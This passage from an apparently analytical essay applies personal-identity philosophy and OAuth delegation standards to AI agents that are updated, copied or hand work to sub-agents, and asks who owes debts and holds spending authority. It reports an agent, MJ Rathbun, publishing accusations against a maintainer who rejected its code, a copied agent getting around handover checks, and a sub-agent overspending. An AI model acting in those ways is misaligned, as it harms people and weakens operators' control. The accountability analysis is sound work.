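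In the example, each version is strongly connected to the one before it, since 80 per cent is well above Parfit's suggested threshold of half. These overlapping connections make the last version psychologically continuous with the first, so the Psychological Criterion counts them as the same agent, provided that nobody has made a copy. But direct connections to the original fall below half after the fourth update, and by the sixth about three-quarters of the original has gone.

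Suppose the original agent had contributed good code for months and had always accepted rejection politely. If the updates affected dispositions at random, there is only about a one-in-four chance that it still has its original disposition to accept rejection. Its old record therefore gives a maintainer little reason to expect politeness now, even if it is called "the same agent". The maintainer has no particular reason to expect trouble either, because the new disposition might be just as good. Tests of the current version would be better evidence.

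A change of model makes the calculation harder because the result depends on what we count. Switching providers may preserve everything if we count only notes and written goals, but if we count dispositions that come from the weights, one switch could remove more than half of what we count and break the chain. An operator could truthfully describe the same change as a complete replacement or as no change to the agent's memory.

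### Correcting the article, stopping the agent and finding its operator

To get a correction, Shambaugh needed only the name and accounts to stay the same. Any model with the logins could have removed the article or posted an apology that readers would connect with it. The agent did post an apology, but people who followed a direct link to the article could still read the original accusations.

Shambaugh received a better correction from the news site Ars Technica, which had published quotations that an AI tool invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the story and admitted the error, and its reporter took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as reputation working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed to win back their trust. Rathbun's operator could abandon the name and lose almost nothing, so an apology under that name was worth much less. The apology was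 a useful sign of better behaviour only if the agent's dispositions lasted, and a change of model or file could undo them.

Only the operator could stop the agent, because that required control of the running installation. A model provider could have cut off access, but the operator was already using several providers. GitHub could have suspended the account, but the software would still have been running on the operator's machine and able to open another account. The account went silent after Shambaugh's request, but an outsider could not tell whether the agent had been shut down or had moved to a new name.

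Finding the operator required a record connecting the account to a person. A Hacker News commenter thought GitHub could identify the operator if it chose to or if a court ordered it. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the person's location but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. He called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners and make operators liable. Even if Rathbun had kept one model, one unedited file and a complete memory throughout, Shambaugh would not have known whom to ask for compensation.

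## An agent copied into two

The operator of MJ Rathbun changed the agent's models, but as far as anyone knows only one Rathbun was running at a time. If an operator copies an agent, the two resulting agents may have an equal claim to be the one that made a promise or received a spending limit.

Suppose an operator runs a purchasing agent, A, which may spend €10,000 and has promised to pay a supplier €6,000 on Friday. On Monday the operator copies A, with its full memory, onto two servers and shuts the original down. The copies, B and C, have the same first-person notes about the limit and the promise, and neither has a note about the other.

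The two copies can overspend or miss the payment even if both act in good faith. If both keep the promise, the supplier receives €12,000. If each then spends the €4,000 that its notes show as left over, together they will have spent €20,000 against a limit of €10,000. If the operator tells both copies about the fork but not which of them should pay, each may leave the payment to the other.

If the promise is legally the operator's, the copying doesn't change who owes the €6,000. The outcome is less clear if the debt and the authority belong to the agent itself, and the main theories of fission imply different results.

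### Neither copy is the original

Parfit's argument starts from an imaginary operation, which David Shoemaker describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005). A man is a triplet whose two brothers have irreversible brain damage. Each half of his brain can do everything the other half can. A surgeon transplants one half into each brother, and both patients wake up with the man's memories, plans and character.

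1. He is not both patients. If he were identical with each of them, they would be identical with each other, because identity is transitive, and they are two people.
2. He is not just one of them. Both have exactly the same relation to him, so nothing favours either.
3. He is therefore neither of them.
4. But this is very unlike dying. Both patients will carry out his intentions, and if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived. It is hard to see how a second success could turn survival into death.
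5. Nearly everything that matters in ordinary survival is therefore still present, although identity is not. What matters must be psychological continuity and connectedness, which Parfit calls *relation R* and which one person can have to two.

Parfit did not think step 3 uncovers a hidden fact. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* explain that, in his view, there is no fact about which description of the case is true, and "neither" may be the best description.

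If only the agent that made the promise can owe the €6,000, the debt disappeared at noon, because neither B nor C is that agent. An operator could then cancel any such debt by making two copies and deleting the original. The €10,000 authority would disappear as well. That would prevent overspending, but neither B nor C would be authorized to buy anything, and the supplier would remain unpaid.

Parfit left open whether concerns that used to rest on identity should now rest on relation R, though Shoemaker thinks that is the most plausible option. If they should, B and C would both inherit the promise and the authority. The debt would survive, but the two copies could spend €20,000 between them. Step 4 is about what the man has reason to fear, and a second survivor takes nothing away from him, but a second copy of a spending limit can cost the operator another €10,000.

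### Two agents from the start

The American philosopher David Lewis replied to Parfit in 1976 that identity can still be what matters. On Lewis's theory, a person is extended in time and made up of stages, much as a road is made up of stretches. Two people can share their early stages, just as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. Both patients therefore existed before the operation, although nobody could have told them apart. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* point out that on this theory relation R connects stages, while identity concerns whole persons. One stage can therefore have relation R to two later stages without one person being identical with two.

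If Lewis is right, B and C both already existed when "A" wrote to the supplier, so two parties made the promise, although the supplier received one email and thought it was dealing with one agent. The natural reading is that they jointly promised a single payment of €6,000. The spending authority is harder to interpret, because the operator was unknowingly addressing two agents when it wrote "you may spend €10,000", and that could mean €10,000 each or €10,000 between them.

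The number of parties also depends on what happens later. If the operator cancels the copying at 11:59, only one agent ever made the promise. Shoemaker finds it odd that the number of people "I" refers to now should depend on the future. An auditor also could not count the parties to last week's agreement without knowing whether anyone will copy one of them next week.

Parfit replied to Lewis in the same year with an argument about the time before the division. B and C share their present stage then, so B's present stage has relation R to C's later stages. But on Lewis's theory B and C are different agents, so the relation that matters again holds without identity.

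Lewis later restated the objection with a case in which one of the two people dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. Before the division, they shared a single desire to survive. The long-lived person gets what they wanted, but it is hard to say that the short-lived one does. Lewis suggested that the shared desire is only that at least one of them should survive. Critics replied that whether a person's desire to survive is fulfilled would then depend on what happens to someone else, which is hardly the common-sense view Lewis wanted to protect.

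"At least one of us" suits a debt quite well, though it may be a strained account of wanting to survive. The supplier needs at least one of B and C to pay. A spending limit instead requires that B and C together spend at most €10,000. Their shared past cannot guarantee this, because after noon neither has a record of what the other is spending.

### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grew out of the earlier one, is close enough to it, and is closer than any rival. He illustrated this with an imagined history of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Three members reach Istanbul, keep meeting, and hear that all the others are dead. They seem to be what is left of the Circle. Then they learn that nine other members have been meeting in America. On Nozick's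 account, the American group is the Circle and the Istanbul group is an offshoot.

Nozick's view gives a sensible result for a common kind of copying. If the operator leaves A running and starts a single copy on another server, A is its own closest continuer, so the promise and the €10,000 stay with A alone.

If two continuers are equally close, Nozick holds that neither is the original, so again no one owes the debt. Exact ties would be rare in his example of exiled philosophers, but copying files normally produces them. A trivial difference would break the tie. If C's copy lost one note about delivery times, B would be A, would owe €6,000 and could spend €10,000. An operator could therefore escape the debt by making both copies perfect, or assign it to B by deleting a note from C.

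The supplier also couldn't determine from examining B alone whether B owes it anything. If C's server fails to start, B is the only continuer and owes the money. If C's server starts, B owes nothing, even though B's files are the same in both cases.

The narrative theorist Schechtman has more recently argued that identity depends partly on how other people treat someone. According to Shoemaker's summary, she thinks that if fission happened only once or very rarely, the original person's spouse, bank and employer would treat the survivors so differently that neither could count as that person. If it happened all the time, the survivors would be living a different form of life, and our conditions for identity would not apply. Software agents are much closer to the second case because they are routinely copied, so it may be up to banks, suppliers and operators to decide what a copy inherits.

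### Responsibility without identity

Many philosophers hold that people can be responsible only for what they themselves did. Parents who answer for a child's behaviour fit this rule, because they answer for their own poor supervision. Shoemaker uses fission to challenge the rule. Suppose X robs a bank and then divides into Y and Z. Both remember the theft, are still excited by the getaway and intend to spend the money. It seems that both are at least partly responsible, yet neither is identical with X. If responsibility requires identity, no one is responsible for the robbery after X divides.

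He considers the conclusion that responsibility requires ownership of an action, not identity with whoever performed it. If ownership passes through psychological continuity, Y and Z can both own the robbery. Jeff Sebo argues for a similar separation of responsibility from identity in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015). Sebo thinks we would still be responsible for most or all of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds.

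Someone who accepts Lewis's theory can still keep the identity requirement by saying that Y and Z were both there and both robbed the bank. Shoemaker replies that this may make Y responsible for too much. If Y is united with X, and X with Z, Lewis's followers have to explain why Y is not also responsible for what Z does after the division.

A more serious objection is that psychological continuity may be the wrong test of ownership. Shoemaker describes a man named Johann whose brain tumour slowly turns him into Sebastian, who has a very different mind. Each day's mind is continuous with the previous day's, but we would hesitate to blame Sebastian for what Johann did. Conversely, a sudden brain injury might break someone's psychological continuity but leave intact the part of her character that led to an earlier act, and that act might still be hers. Shoemaker's argument gives good reason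 to doubt that identity is necessary for accountability, but ownership still needs a better definition.

B and C at 12:01 are an easier case than Johann, because the only change is that there are now two of them. Both can own A's promise. That doesn't have to double the sum owed, just as two robbers who are both responsible for stolen money have to return it only once.

Copying A into B and C does not make C responsible for what B does next. Parfit (1993) points out that psychological continuity is transitive only in one direction in time. A is continuous with both B and C, but B and C are not continuous with each other. If B breaks a new agreement, C has not broken it, although the operator should check whether C has the same fault.

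The argument does not extend to authority. Any number of successors can be answerable for a past act, but permission to spend comes from the operator. An agent can remember a permission it no longer has, just as a former employee can remember the limit on the company card.

### Companies that divide

Companies often divide and merge, so courts have had to decide who is liable for their debts and crimes. *Successor Identity* (Diamantis, 2019) traces the American rules. American courts once treated a company's dissolution like a person's death, which ended its criminal liability. By similar reasoning, A's debt would disappear at noon. Courts and legislatures have since abandoned this approach, and in 1989 a federal appeals court held that a bank could not escape punishment by merging with another.

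If a company X divides into Y and Z, its civil debts and its criminal liability follow different rules. The agreement between Y and Z determines who takes the debts, and courts presume that each debt follows the line of business it came from. But X generally needs a creditor's consent before it can pass a debt to the new company. For crimes, Diamantis thinks the likely result is that both Y and Z remain liable and prosecutors can pursue either or both. If companies could assign guilt by contract, they could easily cheat. Jennings, in *The Market for Corporate Criminals*, adds that a company's buyer can use a contract to make the seller bear the company's private liabilities, but not its criminal punishment. This may make companies with a criminal past hard to sell.

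The accounting firm Arthur Andersen may have tried something like this after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron. The legal scholar Kathleen Brickey, whom Diamantis quotes, mentions an account in which the firm asked the government to let it spin off its Houston office, so that prosecutors could charge that office alone. The firm and the government never reached an agreement. Brickey thinks the plan had another problem, because the Houston office was not a separate legal entity when staff shredded the documents, so only Andersen could have committed the crime. Her reasoning is the reverse of Lewis's, since she holds that a later division doesn't change how many parties existed at the time of the act.

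Diamantis considers automatic criminal liability too crude. He defines a company's "criminal identity" as the organisational defects that caused or enabled its crime, and would punish a successor only if it inherited them. A company would then have a strong reason to fix those defects when it reorganises. He admits that this weakens the incentive to avoid crime, since a company could offend now and reform later. Companies can also reorganise to hide or limit their liability (Diamantis, 2018, *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*), so a court would have to check that the defects had really been fixed.

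His proposal covers only punishment. Restitution and contract debts would follow their own rules, so a successor could be the same company as its predecessor in contract law and a different one in criminal law. This separation is useful in A's case. If A had a fault that made it pay some invoices twice, and the operator repaired C before starting it, there would be little reason to suspend C for A's mistakes, but the €6,000 would still be owed. The consent requirement is also useful because it would prevent the operator from giving the debt to B and then leaving B without any money.

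Copying an agent differs from dividing a company in what happens to spending authority. A company that divides must also divide its bank balance, because the bank keeps the record and will not pay out the same €10,000 twice. When an agent's spending limit is recorded only in its memory, each copy keeps the full limit, so two copies could together spend twice the intended amount.

### Copying memory without copying authority

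In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) propose a way to prevent this. Their software, Enoch, lets an agent move between models, machines and chat services. They treat the lasting agent as a combination of an identity record, a memory and a versioned body of code. A copy of all three is the agent's successor only if it also has an attributable lineage, which is a record of how each version came from the one before, and the authority to continue, which copying the memory does not transfer.

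The agent's authority depends on a number that increases with each handover. Before a move, the operator stops the old installation from taking new work and raises the number. The software, Enoch, checks the saved state, loads it on the new machine and activates the agent there. It then rejects any process that presents an old number. Suppose A was running under number 7 and the operator chooses B as its successor, under number 8. Enoch would refuse payments from C, which has the same memory as B but not the current number.

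Zhao and Zhao would call C a replica. They reserve "fork" for a copy that the operator sets up as an independently governed agent, with a new identity and its own private memory.

They tested the system on an established agent, which they moved from a laptop to a desktop and back. They then switched its model and controlling software from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and its chat service from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, stored memory and 22 task numbers survived each change. In a later series they made seven moves to a new system and seven back, and none of the fourteen old installations would run afterwards. These trials were small and supervised, and none involved a copy trying to get around the rule.

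Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that such a copy is the main gap in their proposal. Their numbers work only with software that checks them. If C's memory contains the details of a payment card, the card company will accept them from C as readily as from B. To prevent this, the card company would have to check the numbers itself, the operator would have to cancel the old card, or an outside service would have to decide which copy has authority. Zhao and Zhao also leave open how several authorised copies should share responsibility.

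Their approach works well for the €10,000, because the operator gave that authority and can choose who has it next. It works less well for the €6,000, because the supplier has a claim to that money, and the operator should not be able to defeat the claim by choosing a successor that cannot pay.

### The Fission Non-Identity Theorem

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026), another paper from September 2026, offers what looks like a proof about copies. It is about which physical process, if any, could be the subject of an AI system's experiences. Its theory centers on "causal liability", a term unrelated to legal liability. A process has causal liability when its own choices change the conditions under which the same process makes later ones.

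The Fission Non-Identity Theorem states that if two copies of such a process have distinct lineages, and each meets the theory's conditions for being a candidate subject, then they are numerically distinct candidates. A lineage, in this theory, is a chain of physical causes that leads from each state of a process to the next.

The proof is that the copies have distinct lineages and each candidate belongs to its own lineage, so there are two candidates. The first step is the theorem's own "if" clause, and the second is the theory's way of counting subjects. The proof cites the definition of a lineage to support the first step, but that definition covers only what makes a series of states a lineage, not when two lineages with a common beginning count as distinct. The conclusion follows, but the definitions and the "if" clause already contain it, so the theorem gives no independent reason to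 accept it.

The theorem also doesn't settle how B and C are related to A, which is what Parfit, Lewis and Nozick disagree about. All three agree that B and C are distinct. The theorem doesn't determine whether either of them is A. Together with the transitivity of identity, it does imply that A cannot be both, but that is the first step of Parfit's argument.

The "if" clause is the part worth testing. If B and C write to a shared memory and act on each other's notes, they may not have separate lineages. Khadangi gives a related test elsewhere in the paper, which is to cut the causal links between two processes and see whether each still meets the conditions by itself.

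*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), a formal study of cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules), is more open about its assumptions. It lists the verdicts its definitions were designed to produce, so readers can judge the definitions by whether those verdicts are right. One verdict is that two exact copies count as distinct individuals if they cannot affect each other. If a disturbance in one can pass to the other, the definitions do not establish that they are distinct.

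Khadangi's lineages would in any case be a poor way to track debts, because a lineage ends when someone stops a process and rebuilds it from a stored record. In 12 trials, Khadangi shut down a running model and rebuilt it in a new process. The rebuilt model's calculations matched the original's exactly, but under the theory the old lineage had still ended. If promises followed lineages, the operator could cancel the €6,000 debt by restarting A, without making a second copy.

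### Three rules for forks

An operator or a regulator could instead adopt a rule in advance. Under a rule of *one named successor*, the operator names B, which takes over both the promise and the €10,000, while C starts with neither. Under *shared liability*, B and C are each liable for the full €6,000 until one of them pays it. Under *divided authority*, the copies split the €10,000. An even split would leave each copy with €5,000, too little to pay the supplier €6,000, so the operator would have to reserve €6,000 for the copy that will pay and divide only the remaining €4,000.

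The rules differ in how easily an operator can cheat. If the rule requires one named successor, the operator could name B, delete B the next day and carry on business through C. Company law suggests requiring the supplier's agreement before the debt can move to B alone. Shared liability makes this trick useless because every copy carries the debt. However, it doesn't limit spending, so if both copies keep the full authority, they can still spend €20,000 together.

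Dividing an agent's spending authority among its copies limits their total spending. If an operator halves the budget at each of three successive forks, the eight resulting copies have €1,250 each, which adds up to the original €10,000. The operator could still cheat a supplier by leaving the debt with a copy whose share is too small to pay it, so the copy that owes the debt has to keep the money reserved for it. The operator could also make a copy and not report it. The limit is therefore safe only if the remaining budget is recorded outside the agents, for example by a bank that deducts every payment from one balance, whichever copy requests it.

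A later copy that did nothing wrong raises the opposite concern. Suppose that in October the operator restores a backup of A from that Monday morning and uses it to translate catalogues. This copy, D, has the promise in its memory but has never handled a payment. If the €6,000 is still unpaid, shared liability makes D answerable for it, and a hundred copies like D would be answerable for the same invoice. If the rule also extended penalties to every copy, D could be suspended for something B did wrong in September, which continuity with A does not justify.

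D fares much better under the rule of one named successor, where it would owe nothing and have no authority to spend. Dividing authority has a similar result as long as D starts with a share of zero. Neither rule shows that D is safe to use. If A had a fault when the operator made the backup, D probably has it too, and Diamantis's test would justify correcting D even though D owes the supplier nothing.

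A combination works better than any of the three alone. The operator remains liable for the €6,000 whatever it does with the copies, it names B to make the payment, and the bank holds one balance of €10,000 for all of them. The debt then neither disappears nor doubles, spending stays within the limit, and D can translate its catalogues. This arrangement needs an operator the supplier can identify, which Shambaugh did not have. Without one, shared liability gives the supplier more than one agent to pursue, but the supplier will recover nothing unless the copies have money or, as some proposals suggest, a company holds money for them.

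These rules apply to full copies, which start with everything the original knew. A sub-agent with a narrower task may need only one supplier's address and €500 of the budget, so the agent that starts it has to decide how much to pass on.

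## An agent that hands work to sub-agents

Ines manages one of the bakeries and needs a second-hand dough mixer. At nine in the morning she asks Tally to find one and to spend no more than €500 in total. Tally starts a research sub-agent, research-1, which compares dealers' price lists and recommends a mixer at €430. Tally then starts a payment sub-agent, payment-1, which pays the dealer €430. The dealer's payment page also offers a two-year warranty for €190, and payment-1 buys that too. By half past nine both sub-agents have stopped running, and the total is €620, which is €120 over Ines's limit.

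The bank accepted both payments because payment-1 presented a valid credential for payments of up to €500 each. To work out what went wrong, the bakery chain needs to know what that credential established.

### What a credential proves

Online services usually issue credentials as *tokens*, which are short digital records that the receiving service can check. Many are bearer tokens. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares these to cash, because a thief can often use a stolen one. A safer design ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the software must prove it holds that key to use the token. If payment-1 presents such a token, the bank knows that the sender controls payment-1's key. If the bank trusts the token's issuer, it also knows who gave payment-1 permission to pay and what the permission covers.

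The token is no evidence that payment-1 is careful with money or that its goals match Ines's. Like Tally's certificate, it also stays valid when the agent's weights change. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the sign-in standards body OpenID Foundation, South argues that an agent's identity should therefore include its model, version and capabilities, so that services can decide how much access to allow. But an operator could misstate these details or forget to update them.

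Remote attestation is a stronger method, in which a computer supplies evidence of what software it was running and how that software was configured. It could reveal that the chain had changed payment-1 since its last audit. Someone would still have to test how the new configuration behaves. Evidence from the chain's computer also would not cover weights running in the developer's data centre.

A credential may not identify a single agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that standards have not always distinguished software from a particular running instance of it. If the chain ran forty payment sub-agents under one identifier, the bank could not tell from its log which one bought the warranty.

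Some services also let any program register and receive credentials without naming a developer or company. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. An agent like MJ Rathbun could hold a valid credential of this kind, and the credential would not help the agent's victim find the operator.

### How token exchange works

OAuth lets someone give an application access to something, such as a calendar, without handing over a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, extends OAuth so that software can trade one token for another through an *authorization server*. In a token that records delegation, the *subject* is the person being acted for, and the *actor* is whoever is acting for them. Payment-1 could get its token as follows.

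1. Tally holds a token with Ines as the subject and Tally as the actor. It passes this token to payment-1.
2. Payment-1 sends the server Tally's token and a second one that identifies payment-1. It asks for permission to pay one dealer.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. Tally's token may contain a field naming who else can act for Ines, which the server can use to turn others away.
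4. The server issues a new token. Ines is still the subject, payment-1 is now the actor, and Tally moves into a nested record of earlier actors.

In plain words, the new token contains:

```
subject:      Ines
permission:   pay dealer 81, up to €500 per payment
expires:      10:00
actor:        payment-1
    earlier actor:   Tally
```

Research-1 does not appear in the token because it never held the permission to pay. If a dealer had planted false information on its website to win research-1's recommendation, an investigator would find no sign of this in the token.

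When the bank decides whether to accept a payment, RFC 8693 requires it to consider only the main contents of the token and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as Tally, are "informational only", so the bank may not refuse payment-1 because it distrusts Tally, or allow payment-1 a larger sum because it trusts Tally. This means a service doesn't need to assess every agent in a chain, some of which it may not recognize. But it also means that to stop Tally from making payments through helpers, the authorization server has to refuse the token exchange.

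The new token's permissions depend on what the software requests and what the server's policy allows, so they do not narrow automatically at each exchange. A request that names several permissions and several services asks for every permission at every service. A sub-agent that requested permission to read and to pay, at both the dealer and the bank, would be asking for four rights. Jones advises limiting what software requests, particularly the number of services.

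The standard also leaves much of the record-keeping to whoever runs the server. The server may leave out the actor. It must validate each of the two tokens, but the standard does not require it to check that they belong to the same task. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in their draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that there are no common rules for preserving or validating a chain across several exchanges. Two companies could both follow RFC 8693 and still be unable to rely on each other's chains.

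### The record of the mixer purchase

Tokens expire, so an investigator needs a more lasting record. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four types. Interaction records contain requests and replies, delegation records show who passed which permission to whom, and action records show what happened at a service. Authorization transition records track changes in permission, such as an approval or a cancellation. A shared trace number links all the records of one task. Their proposal is also a draft, and its formats are only illustrations. Adapted to the mixer, the main records would be:

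| Time | Type | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Interaction | Ines | Tally | Find a used mixer, €500 at most in total |
| 09:01 | Delegation | Ines | Tally | Read price lists and pay equipment dealers, up to €500 per payment, until 17:00 |
| 09:02 | Delegation | Tally | research-1 | Read price lists, until 09:30 |
| 09:20 | Delegation | Tally | payment-1 | Pay dealer 81, up to €500 per payment, until 10:00 |
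| 09:24 | Action | payment-1 | Bank | Pay €430 |
| 09:26 | Action | payment-1 | Bank | Pay €190 |

Each sub-agent has fewer permissions than Tally and has them for less time. The mistake is already visible at 09:01, where Ines's total limit of €500 has become €500 per payment. Perhaps the chain's software can only express limits on single payments. Payment-1 spent €120 more than Ines wanted but never exceeded its formal permission.

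The table does not show whether Tally told payment-1 about the total. If Tally wrote "€500 in total", payment-1 ignored or misread a clear instruction. If Tally wrote only "pay dealer 81 for the mixer and anything it needs", most of the blame falls on Tally's instruction. The messages between the two agents would show which instruction Tally gave, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's interaction records can include them. Explaining why payment-1 chose a warranty is harder, because an investigator would need its whole context and might still reach only a plausible guess.

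A delegation record can also leave out whether the delegator had the permission it passed on. In the draft's sample, agent-42 gives a sub-agent permission to send email for 29 minutes, but the sample token for agent-42 covers only a calendar. Agent-42 might hold another token for email, but an investigator would need its other records from the same period to find out.

The mixer is a relatively easy case because one company runs all three agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and the user needs to know which before asking for a refund.

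Under the proposal, each participant keeps its own records, and services record requests as they arrive, whatever the agent reports about them. An independent service can then sign the records and register them in a log that nobody can rewrite without detection. The draft assumes that the agent is not trustworthy. It does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to keep records or operators who all collude. Kühlewind and Birkholz also state that it does not address the alignment of the model behind the agent, so even a perfect record of the warranty purchase would leave payment-1 just as likely to buy another.

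### When the log names only the user

Suppose Ines had instead given Tally her own bank login, and Tally had passed it to payment-1. The bank's log would show that Ines paid €430 at 09:24 and €190 at 09:26. RFC 8693 calls a similar arrangement *impersonation*, in which the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. The standard allows it, and a token exchange that doesn't include a token for the actor can only produce an impersonation token. An impersonation token can at least be limited to a few actions and expire quickly, whereas Ines's login would let payment-1 do everything she can do at the bank.

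According to South, an agent's requests often look exactly like the user's own in a service's logs. Agents that work through a web browser make this worse, because they click the same buttons as a person and bypass the controls a service has built for software.

With such a log, Ines would struggle to prove that she did not buy the warranty herself. If she had bought it and blamed an agent, the chain would struggle to prove that she was the buyer. She also could not cut off payment-1 without changing her login, which would stop every other program that uses that login. A log that names both Ines and payment-1 would rule out Ines having clicked the button, unless she had access to payment-1's key, but it would not settle who should bear the €120 cost.

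### Standards in late 2026

RFC 8693 has been an approved internet standards document since January 2020, well before today's AI agents. Most of the work specific to agents is still at the proposal stage.

The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) announced South's paper on 7 October 2025. The paper, which is not a standard, finds that existing methods work well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation, but not when agents cross organisational boundaries or keep working long after the user has left. It lists chains of sub-agents among the main unsolved problems.

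In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) repeated some of this in reply to a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The foundation said it was focusing on the gap between what people expect of agents' identity systems and what developers have built. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) also calls for "a strong identity foundation" for agentic AI. Neither the request nor the post sets requirements that a company could follow.

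The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFC series, has divided the subject among several groups. According to IETF slides from July 2026, the OAuth group handles authorization, and a group called WIMSE handles the identity of agents and other running software. Other groups were forming to work on how agents find one another and communicate. Several people have submitted drafts to fill the gaps in RFC 8693. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to record actors and label each one by type. That draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless its author renewed it. Prasad and colleagues' draft runs until 17 December, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's until March 2027. All three are individual proposals, which anyone can submit.

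The IETF does not yet have a working group on auditing. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a meeting on the subject, and the IETF declined on 6 July. In November, a meeting did take place in San Francisco as a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a topic has enough support for a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the proposed group's scope and charter. In early December there appeared to be no published minutes or decision, so it is not publicly known whether the group will go ahead. Even if it does, agreeing on a standard usually takes years.

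### A part, a copy or an employee

Kühlewind and Birkholz define a sub-agent as an agent that another agent invokes. They stress that the term describes an agent's position, not a special kind of agent, so the same program could be a sub-agent in the morning and coordinate others in the afternoon. The definition doesn't specify how a sub-agent is related to its parent, and the answer affects what the chain should do about the €120.

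If payment-1 is a *part* of Tally, then Tally bought the warranty, much as Air Canada gave the wrong answer through a part of its website. This view suits an outsider, such as a dealer waiting for money who doesn't want to hear that a different sub-agent placed the order. It is less useful inside the company, where someone has to find out which part failed. It also cannot be right for the airline's agent in the flight example, which belongs to another company and was running before the user asked for anything.

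Even if payment-1 runs on Tally's weights, it is not a fork of Tally, because it started with a fresh context and one task. It may well share Tally's dispositions but not its knowledge. If the chain has saved payment-1's context and can still run the same version of the model, it could repeat the purchase a hundred times with a dummy bank account. If the agent buys the warranty 80 times, the fault probably lies in the weights or the instructions, which other agents may share. The original purchase was a rare error if the agent buys the warranty only twice. In either case, Tally isn't to blame for the purchase just because it shares weights with payment-1.

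South compares an agent in a company to a "non-human employee". An employee has a separate identity and limited authority, and can be at fault while the employer pays. The comparison works for payment-1 if the employer is the bakery chain, not Tally, which has no money. Tally is more like a supervisor, who usually answers for giving bad instructions or failing to check the work, but not for everything a subordinate does. So Tally's instructions need correcting if it left out the total limit, while payment-1's configuration needs correcting if it ignored the limit. The chain bears the cost either way, and should ask why it gave either agent a credential that could not enforce a total.

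An agent from another company is more like a contractor than an employee. Even if the user's assistant chose the booking agency badly, the agency is still accountable for its own agent's mistakes.

### Withdrawing permission down the chain

The comparisons also differ over what should happen when somebody cancels the parent's permission. Suppose Ines sees the first payment at 09:25 and withdraws Tally's permission to pay. If payment-1 is a part of Tally, it should stop at once, but if it is an employee of the chain, it may carry on, since employees keep their jobs when their supervisor is dismissed.

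RFC 8693 is closer to the second result by default. An exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, and whether a cancellation passes down the chain depends on the system. Payment-1's token lasts until 10:00, so the €190 payment at 09:26 could still go through. Ines would reasonably object, because payment-1 was spending her money on her authority. Even if each sub-agent has its own identity in the chain, it should lose the permissions it got through Tally when Tally loses them.

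This is harder with tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. Tally could give payment-1 a restricted version of its own token, and payment-1 could restrict it again for a helper, without any central server having a record of the helper. The method is fast and works between organisations, but South describes cancelling such tokens as a largely unsolved problem. One partial solution is a shared system through which services notify each other almost immediately when someone withdraws a permission. It works only if the services at the end of the chain are set up to receive these notices.

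The alternative is to limit the damage in advance. RFC 8693 gives an example of a token valid for one minute. If payment-1 had received one at 09:24, it would have needed a new token to buy the warranty two minutes later, and the server could have refused. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token valid for a single payment would have stopped the €190 purchase even if Ines had been asleep, but it would not have prevented one payment of €499 for the wrong mixer.

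### Sub-agents that no longer exist

Payment-1 ran for less than ten minutes, and Ines may not notice the warranty until her accounts arrive in January. By then, nobody can question payment-1. If Tally is still running, it can describe what payment-1 did. But unless Tally kept the messages, its description is no better than one from any other agent that reads the bank statement.

If the chain treats payment-1 as a part of Tally, it might keep only Tally's log, which may not record the choice to buy the warranty. An employer, by contrast, expects to keep records of people who have left. The chain should at least keep payment-1's identifier, permissions and messages, and the version of the model it used. It should never give the identifier to another agent. An investigator can use payment-1's public key, the half of a key pair that others use to check signatures, to verify its signed records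 after its private key is gone.

Ending an agent's process does not necessarily end its identity. South distinguishes cancelling an agent's current credentials from removing its registration and access rights everywhere. If the chain only cancelled the credentials, an intruder might later revive payment-1's account. The chain therefore has to remove payment-1's access everywhere but keep its history, because deleting everything about the agent would destroy the evidence.

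### The privacy objection

Complete records would help Ines recover €120, but they could also expose a lot about people who use agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would learn little from a visit to its website alone, but if the agent passed on the whole request, the airline might learn about the person's health, budget and plans to change jobs. An identifier that stayed the same at every service could also let companies combine these details into a profile.

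Kühlewind and Birkholz accept much of this objection. They note that a shared trace number reveals that a larger task exists and roughly how big it is, and that a full chain reveals who took part earlier. Even a log entry with no readable content shows when something happened.

The main reply is that an investigator may need the whole delegation chain, but a service rarely does. The bank needs to know that payment-1 may spend the chain's money and how much, but not that Ines's mixer broke or that research-1 compared five dealers. Flanagan points out that an agent can often prove it has permission without identifying the person who gave it. RFC 8693 already tells organisations to include only necessary data in tokens, and allows a pseudonym in place of the user's name. Prasad and colleagues' draft includes versions that disclose the whole delegation chain, a subset of it or only the actor.

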